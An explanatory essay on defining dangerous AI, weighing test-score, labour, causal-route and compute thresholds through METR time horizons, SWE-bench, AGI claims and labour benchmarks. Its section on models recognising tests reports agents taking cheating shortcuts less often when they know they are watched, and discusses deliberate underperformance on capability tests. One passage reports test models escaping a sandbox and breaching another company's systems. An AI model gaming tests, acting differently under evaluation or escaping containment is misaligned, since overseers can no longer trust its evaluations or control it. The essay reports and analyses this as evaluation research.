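# Defining dangerous AI by its causal route to world impact rather than by task scores

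## What a definition of dangerous AI is for

A definition of dangerous AI separates systems that could do damage on a very large scale from those that could not. Companies need one to decide when a model requires extra safeguards, and legislators need one to decide which developers a law covers. For years, artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has served as the threshold. The term usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Other definitions replace general intelligence with a causal route, the steps by which a system would come to have a large effect on the world, such as running its own research, then improving itself, then controlling factories. The choice matters because these definitions identify different systems as dangerous, and at different times.

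### Two announcements and no test

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He had also said in an interview before the launch, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

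That weekend Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He was responding to the news that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's processors, as Duprey (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*. It was his second such declaration of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he cited the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, for the first. It is easy to declare twice, on different evidence, that AGI has arrived when nobody has specified what would count as evidence against it.

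The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It then compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The results were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. Nobody had tested Astra for some of the proposed abilities, and for Turing's game the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models.

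The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a model in an unfamiliar environment without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model can carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%. If the pass mark for AGI were 90%, the same model would count as AGI with the adapter but not without it. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh doubted that a *general* ability could ever have a single test, as ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* reported.

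It was also unclear which system the claims were about. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society sensibly refused to credit Astra with the discovery as well. But a definition that rates one model at a time will understate what a company can do when its capabilities are spread over several models.

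A much narrower label did have consequences that week. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had classed as "critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests and kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers, steps it could take without deciding whether Astra was AGI.

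### Why the same system passes and fails

In June 2026, three months before the announcements, Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, had worked through how a claim of this kind gets its force. The method was to sort published definitions of AGI by what each one counts as the achievement, and to choose one example to stand for each family. Aguilera Briones then graded every example low, partial or high on five criteria:

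- whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test;
- whether the definition requires breadth;
- whether the role of autonomy is explicit;
- whether it is clear whom the system has to match;
- whether the rule keeps its meaning over time.

A separate audit assigned no grades but recorded who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check it from outside, and who may change the rule.

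The argument examined, a composite of arguments from 2023 to 2025, was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Whether it was judged correct depended on the family of definitions used.

| Family | What counts as the achievement | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance superiority | Doing tasks as well as people or better | Can pass, given a favourable choice of tasks |
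| Economic substitution | Doing most paid work | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces labour |
| Capability ontology | A place on a grid of depth and breadth of skill | Fails: the systems rank as "Emerging" |
| Psychometric parity | Matching an educated adult across the whole range of mental abilities | Fails: long-term memory is too weak |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | Fails: the best entry solved about a quarter of the puzzles |
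| Deflationary view | Nothing, since it rejects any single threshold | No verdict |

The only family of definitions under which the claim could pass also had the worst grades, with a partial on testability and a low on everything else. That family's weakness is that whoever makes the claim also picks the tasks. Aguilera Briones traced the claim's persuasive force to the phrase "well-educated adult", which has different meanings in two of the families. Under a performance definition, a system has to beat the adult on many separate tasks. Under a psychometric definition, it has to match the adult on every major ability, including remembering last month. The claim uses the phrase in a way that suggests the stricter psychometric standard, but it applies the easier performance standard.

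Defenders of the claim can reasonably reply that once a system can handle most of an educated person's job, requiring human-like memory or success on contrived puzzles looks like changing the standard after the system has met it. Aguilera Briones accepted that this reply has force, but classed it as an argument about which definition should apply, which people should make openly while declaring their interest in the outcome.

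One person chose the audit's definitions, wrote the criteria and gave the grades, and no second rater has tried to reproduce them. The evidence is also old for this field. The failing grade on skill acquisition rested on a 2025 competition entry that solved 24% of an earlier ARC benchmark, and Astra's results on the successor make that grade doubtful today. Even with better models, though, the answer still depends on the definition, only in different families.

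Aguilera Briones openly chose at the start to set criteria for a definition meant to settle publicly whether AGI exists. A definition meant to trigger early protective action would need to weight those criteria differently, because it can tolerate false alarms that a public verdict cannot. A false alarm causes some months of delay and some expense, whereas the harm from missing a dangerous system may be impossible to put right.

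AI also does not have to be general to be dangerous. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written before Astra, Todd gave the best reason for drawing the line at the human level: AI with narrower abilities than ours remains a tool, while AI that can do almost everything we can do could act as an independent agent. That is a good reason to care about AGI, but a weaker reason to use AGI as an alarm, because systems well short of general intelligence might already pose serious risks in hacking, biology and persuasion, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND.

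### Four kinds of threshold

The definitions in use come down to four kinds, and they differ in what someone has to measure.

A *score threshold* is met when a system reaches a set result on tests. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would take success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, a percentage across ten mental abilities, could be used the same way. A *labour threshold* is met when AI can do, or does, a set share of human work. OpenAI's charter uses one when it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

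A *route definition* names steps towards a large effect on the world. An early example is Holden Karnofsky's PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). Such definitions are appealing partly because, as Todd noted, AI that can automate AI research could exist before AI that can do most other jobs, and could speed up everything that follows.

An *input threshold* limits what goes into a system, regardless of its abilities. It usually applies to every model whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, exceeds a stated amount. Sarma and colleagues saw why this appeals to officials, who can observe inputs more easily than abilities, but called the measure crude. The same compute can produce quite different abilities, developers can stay just under the threshold, and companies often keep their compute figures secret.

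All four rely on proxies, meaning measurable things that stand in for something harder to measure. People fear a system that takes events out of human hands or helps somebody cause mass harm, but the things they can count are exam results, jobs or operations. A proxy is useful as long as it tracks what it stands for, and the literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes two laws in which that link broke. In the 1990s, US export controls covered computers above 195 million theoretical operations per second. As computers got faster, officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries. The Outer Space Treaty banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could take nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them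 in orbit. A threshold for AI has to remain effective despite both technical progress and deliberate attempts to get around it.

Defining dangerous AI by its causal route to world impact ties the definition more closely to what people fear. A system that runs its own research has already taken one of the feared steps, whereas a high exam score only tends to accompany them. Evaluators will still need proxies to detect that step, such as how many days a system works without instructions, but these proxies are closer to the feared outcome than exam scores are.

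### Can do, and is deployed to do

Timing depends on which stage is measured. Sarma and colleagues separated three: an ability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system; then the system enters products and workflows; then the effects show in productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing took two to four decades to arrive after factories began to adopt electricity. The gaps can also be short, since software spreads through the cloud and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

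*Leading indicators* appear before the event of concern, and *lagging indicators* appear once it is under way. Job losses are a lagging indicator of what AI can do. They may come early enough for a ministry planning to retrain workers, but they come far too late to warn of dangerous abilities. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models still in testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Harm can therefore occur before a model is released, and before employment statistics change. Sarma and colleagues ranked the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains, and this speedup happens almost entirely inside the laboratories.

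### Three tests for a definition

A definition meant for protection has to give warning early enough to act on. How early depends on who has to act. Six months is ample time for a company to decide whether to release a model, but far too little for a legislature to respond. In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

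Evaluation also has to be tractable, meaning a competent outsider can determine with reasonable effort whether a system meets the definition. Labour thresholds are hard to evaluate because measuring what share of all paid work AI could do is an enormous and contested task. Benchmarks are easier to run, but leading ones often saturate within two years of release, after which they no longer distinguish between strong models.

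Finally, the definition has to work as a trigger, a stated condition that obliges a company or a government to do something. It should be hard to game and make clear in advance which systems it covers. AGI has a poor record as a trigger. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, and that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration that it had been reached. By April 2026, as Aguilera Briones recounts, they had made the licence non-exclusive and the remaining payments independent of any technological milestone. They gave no reason, but the arrangement had lasted only about half a year, even though both companies had good lawyers and a great deal of money at stake.

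The three demands conflict with each other. Sarma and colleagues suggested that planners should stop assuming slow progress if AI systems automated more than half of AI research. This trigger is specific and plausibly early, but only the laboratories can measure that share well, and they have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose it.

### Two invented systems

Suppose a regulator has time to examine only one of two systems. System A scores 98% on a broad set of tests. It writes, codes and analyses data very well, but people have to set its research agenda, and it stops when the task is done. System B scores 70% on the same tests and is poor at most office work. But if it is given computers and a field of study, it reads its earlier results, picks the next question, designs and runs the experiment, and carries on for weeks without anyone making these choices for it. Training A took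 three times as much compute as training B.

| Kind of definition | Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score threshold | 90% on the battery | Over the line | Under |
| Labour threshold | Can do most paid work | Over, unless the rule requires autonomy | Under |
| Route definition | Chooses and carries out its own research | Under | Over |
| Input threshold | A compute limit set between the two | Over | Under |

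OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems but gives no way to verify autonomy. Whether A meets the labour threshold therefore depends on whether needing an agenda from people counts as a lack of autonomy.

Under three of the four rules, the regulator would focus on A, which is the right choice for someone worried about jobs. The reason to focus on B is that people do not limit its output. Every copy of A needs its own set of instructions, whereas a thousand copies of B could run a thousand research programmes on their own, and the only cost would be computers.

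The route definition can still misjudge which system is more dangerous. B may spend weeks studying the durability of paint, while A could be far more dangerous in the hands of forty capable people with bad intentions. A rule based only on the absence of human direction would miss that danger. B is also harder to assess. Anyone with the test battery can measure the scores in days, but finding out whether B really chooses its own questions requires tracing weeks of its work through logs that its developer owns. The developer can also easily avoid meeting the definition by having an employee approve each new question with a click.

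## Definitions by test score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's mental skills. It scores AI systems against this standard as a percentage, and a system that reaches 100% is AGI.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. For about a century, psychologists have given people many mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests a broad ability, such as working memory or visual processing, and each broad ability divides into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of ten points, weighting them equally to reward breadth.

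They then split the ten points among narrower skills. For long-term memory storage, a system can earn four points for linking pieces of information, such as the name and face of someone new from yesterday, three for retaining the gist of a story or film, and three for exact recall of something like a grocery list. Anyone can do the assessment by hand, setting tasks of each kind with the best tests available at the time and adding up the points. Because there is no fixed set of questions, a developer can't raise the score just by training a model on the answers, but two assessors may give the same model different marks.

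| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 10 |
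| Speed | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **90%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from storing memories, where both models scored zero. The invented system in the last column is an extreme case. It cannot retain anything new from one day to the next, yet its total is the same as that of a system with nine points in every category. Adding up scores is fairly safe for people but much less so for AI, because a person who can do calculus can almost certainly also remember what happened yesterday, while an AI system may not.

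The problem disappears at the top of the scale, since no system can reach 100% with a zero in any ability. But a threshold meant to give advance warning would have to be lower, perhaps 80%, and a total of 80% doesn't show which abilities are missing. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would overcorrect, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. A minimum score for each ability would work better.

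The weights are also strange for a test of danger. Planning is worth one point in a hundred, the same as keeping a musical beat. But Hendrycks and colleagues were measuring human-level cognition. They deliberately left out economic value and physical skills, and they defined several dangerous kinds of AI separately. They also tried to isolate each ability so that a system couldn't make up for a weakness by other means. That is sensible for comparing minds, but a system that makes up for a poor memory by keeping notes in a file could be just as dangerous as one that remembers.

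In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for GPT-5, a 2025 model, and its successors have no official score.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The figure measures task difficulty, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, people often mistake it for the time a model can work alone. A model may finish a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

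To calculate it, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, more than a hundred of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. The model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form, the probability *p* that the model completes a task of human length *t* is

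$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If *h* were 8 hours and *β* were 1, the model would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks.

A model's success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

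Horizons have since grown so much that METR has trouble measuring them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

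ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people. This makes it harder to define dangerous AI by a threshold horizon, because the data are better evidence of how fast horizons grow than of how long they are.

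Equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that they were. Between two minutes and half an hour, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

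METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a professional's day of work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and its human testers know as little about the background as a new hire would. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that benchmark-based estimates of the horizon at an 80% success rate were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times Google's. Naam converted those estimates from scores on a different index, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not a factor of 33.

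METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Its full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Two weeks earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had examined research speed inside one company. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

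Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks resemble choosing one's own research much more than debugging a program does, so they are better evidence about the first steps of a dangerous route. They also take longer to mark, because a person has to read and judge every answer.

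### Code that passes and code that people accept

METR has also tested how well a high score on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, reflects a model's usefulness in practice. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a model receives the code as it was before the fix, with a description of the problem, and writes a change. A program then runs one set of tests to check whether the change solves the problem and another to check whether everything else still works. A score of 60% means that the model's changes passed both sets of tests on 60% of the problems, which does not by itself show that the model could resolve 60% of such problems in real projects.

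For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. These covered 95 problems in three projects and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. METR counted that 68% as 100%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

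Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that had passed the automated tests would not have gone into the project. On average, adjusted acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions, which have little to do with danger. In other cases, the maintainers found that the change hadn't solved the problem or had broken other code. Acceptance also seemed to be improving more slowly than scores, but this result depended on which models METR included, and METR called it weak evidence.

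The comparison put the models at some disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR also expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the finding that half would fail may not apply to current models.

The study shows that scores can overstate how useful a model is, but they don't necessarily overstate its danger to the same degree. An attacker doesn't need tidy code that a maintainer would approve. In hacking, a program succeeds if it breaks into the target, and an automated test can come close to measuring that.

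### Full marks and leaked answers

A low score is often the most informative test result for safety. If a model fails at a simple component of a dangerous activity, evaluators have reason to think it can't yet carry out the whole activity. That reassurance disappears once most models score near the top, because the test can't distinguish a slightly better model from a vastly better one. METR was already close to this point in January, when its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that even the enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete.

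Evaluators can write harder tests, but these get more expensive as models improve. Graduate-level science questions for the GPQA benchmark cost about a hundred thousand dollars, which shocked many academics in 2024. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that if 50 tasks of 32 hours each were added to METR's suite, having two specialists attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of inventing the tasks.

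Scores can also rise without a matching gain in ability. Test questions and their solutions leak into training data, and a model can then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. In February 2026 OpenAI argued that leakage and faulty test design had limited the value of SWE-bench Verified for measuring the best models (Baker 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

Faulty tests can also lower scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes tests that reject valid solutions because the original programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. Epoch AI estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. With that many flaws, a model might be able to reach a 95% threshold only if it had seen the answers.

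*Measuring is not enough anymore*, written by a person who built one of METR's tasks, raises a different worry. The worry is that companies treat the time-horizon chart like Moore's law, the old prediction about the pace of progress in computer chips, and invest enough to keep up with the curve. The chart would then speed up the progress it tracks, even if nobody trained a model on METR's tasks. It is hard to establish how large this effect is, or whether it matters next to the commercial reasons for building better models, and the author is unsure that it adds to the risk overall.

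### Models that recognise a test

A test result is a good guide only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In a note of 16 November 2026, summarised in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves well, and 36 capability evaluations, which examine what it can do. Recent models are increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap.

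A model that can recognise tests could behave well whenever it is being checked, or fail on purpose to hide an ability. It might also recognise a test and do neither, so the question is whether recognition changes what models do.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then told them in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment.

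Anthropic's investigators have also looked inside its models. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, they found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. But Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, as cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

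Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models at OpenAI all did worse on safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Evaluators therefore can't correct for a model recognising a test by adding a fixed safety margin, because they don't know whether the error makes the model look more or less safe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests alongside monitoring during training and deployment, and auditing by people who try to provoke bad behaviour.

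Nearly all of this evidence is about models' conduct rather than their abilities. A score threshold for dangerous abilities would be unreliable if models deliberately did badly on capability tests. None of these studies found that, but there is still reason to keep checking, because the models can already tell when they are taking a capability test.

### What scores do well

Despite these faults, tests are easier to repeat than any other measure of ability. METR can usually evaluate a model in one to two weeks, with about a thousand runs, and it gives every model the same tasks. A company can run a test before release, when it can still add safeguards or hold the model back.

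Some criticisms of scores also matter less for thresholds than for other uses. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much more capable one is than another, since a small difference in score may reflect a large difference in ability. This is a serious problem for measuring whether progress is accelerating, but a threshold only has to show which side of a line a model is on, and a ranking is enough for that.

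Scores also allow forecasts that people can check. In January 2026 Cotra noted that time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the estimate to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, that already seemed much too low. Because the forecast gave a number and a date, Cotra could see within two months that it needed correcting.

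The choice of trend makes a large difference to the warning. At the four-month doubling time given by Newsroom America, the horizon would grow from Opus 4.5's five hours in late 2025 to 40 hours by the end of 2026. On the slower trend, it would reach 40 hours some time after the middle of 2027. Even so, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's measure the best available benchmark "for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's article *Against the METR graph*.

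### A cheap alarm that expires

Score thresholds give good early warning of abilities that people already know how to test, particularly in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. They work poorly for abilities such as choosing a good research question, and they become less precise just as models become more worrying. A regulator who relied on a broad set of tests would still miss the hypothetical System B.

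Test scores are the easiest way to evaluate what a model can do, although this advantage is shrinking as tasks get longer and need human graders. They are appealing as triggers for a rule because they are simple numbers, but a score means little unless the rule also specifies the tools, the number of attempts and the version of the test, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The rule also needs a deadline for replacing the test before it saturates.

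Score thresholds work best when they are set low and trigger a closer examination rather than a ban, so that a false alarm means only a few weeks of scrutiny for the developer. A score below the threshold is reassuring only if the evaluators have good reason to think that the model performed as well as it could.

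## Definitions by replaced human work

A labour threshold is based on the jobs an AI can do rather than the test questions it can answer. The best-known one is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which requires AGI to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Work matters to nearly everyone, but this threshold is harder to measure than it sounds because the charter doesn't define "most", "economically valuable" or "outperform". Different readings of any of these terms can change the threshold considerably.

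### The undefined terms

A definition that requires AI to replace "most" work needs a unit, such as jobs or wages. Suppose an economy has 40 desk workers who earn $100,000 each and 60 manual workers who earn $40,000 each. An AI system that could do all the desk work would cover only 40% of the jobs but 62.5% of the wages. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers to count money. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if it does a job without revealing that it is an AI and the employer hires it. By Mann's definition, AI becomes transformative when it can pass for half of "money-weighted" jobs. This definition specifies the unit and the share, but applying it would require an enormous number of job trials.

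The set of economically valuable tasks changes over time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) points out that when AI makes a task cheap, the task loses economic value and people move to work that AI can't yet do. AI could therefore take over most of what people did for pay in 2018 and still be unable to do most of what they do for pay in 2035. An evaluator could fix the list of jobs at a certain date, but the list would describe the economy less accurately as time passed.

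"Outperform" does not specify which humans a system is compared with. Fletcher and Khan suggest the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a person chosen at random or an average over everyone. It is also unclear whether a system outperforms people if its work is no better than theirs but costs a tenth as much.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI used vague terms not only in its mission statement, where they do little harm, but also in a contract. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". For years afterwards, the partnership included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

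In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had made the condition more concrete. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the charter's wording, so the systems would also have to outperform people. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

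The profit test set a numerical threshold, but profit was a poor measure of ability and a worse one of danger. A company could keep an extremely capable model in its laboratory and earn nothing from it, while a modest model with a billion subscribers might eventually earn the full amount. The phrase "able to generate" also invites dispute, because someone must judge what a system could earn before it has earned it.

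Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration, according to Fortune (2025). That month the companies agreed to have an expert panel judge the matter. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), a verdict that AGI had been reached would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. The companies did not disclose the panel's members, its criteria or their definition of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*.

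On 27 February 2026 the two companies still said that the definition and the process had not changed. The clause ended on 27 April. The new terms from OpenAI (2026) never mention AGI, but they continue the revenue-share payments through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from this phrase that the clause had ended, and The Decoder reported the same. They are almost certainly right, since nothing in the announced terms depends on AGI.

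Fletcher and Khan suspect that a threshold of this kind rewards delay and vagueness about what systems can do. Under this contract, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration that the threshold had been met, and Microsoft from a late one. A developer facing a safety law would nearly always prefer to delay the declaration.

### Three readings, three dates

Even with every term defined, a labour threshold could refer to work that AI *could* do, work that it does *more cheaply* than people, or work that it *has taken over*. Imagine an insurance office where an AI system matches the staff at assessing claims in a 2026 trial. Someone has to check every decision, so the system saves no money until its errors become rare in 2028. Old software, long contracts and cautious regulators keep most of the staff in their jobs until 2034. Depending on the reading, AI replaced human work in this office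 in 2026, 2028 or 2034.

### Work that AI could do

Two benchmarks from October 2025 measure the first reading. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI, covers 44 mostly digital occupations, which together earn $3 trillion a year, from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals in those occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that clients had paid for, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. In both, human judges compared the AI's work with a professional's.

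| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, with published results for 220 | 240 projects |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Animation, architecture, product design, data analysis |
| What counts as success | Judges rate the AI's work as good or better | The same, and a reasonable client would accept it |
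| Best result in October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

GDPval and the benchmark from Mazeika and colleagues both measured AI on "economically valuable" work in the same month, but GDPval's result was nineteen times as high. Mazeika and colleagues explained that GDPval covers tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web search, which AI already did well. Both benchmarks also count a tie with a professional as a success, so a success doesn't necessarily mean that the AI outperformed the professional.

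The best score on the Remote Labor Index has since doubled about every three months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports figures that Anthropic published on 9 November, in which Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The best score can't double twice more because the maximum is 100%.

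Some of the earlier gain came from larger budgets and added criticism. At launch each agent could spend $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised the work until it had no more objections or the money ran out. This is a fair way to find out what AI could do, but the scores reflect these changes as well as progress in the models.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes physical labour, dealing with clients and anything that takes a long time to evaluate, so a score of 41.3% also doesn't mean that AI could do 41.3% of remote work. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that even high scores would not imply that AI could fully automate digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.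 In many jobs, much of the effort goes into working out what the task is.

Epoch AI tried to get closer to an actual job by testing models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average in October 2026. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but under a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. It acknowledges that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

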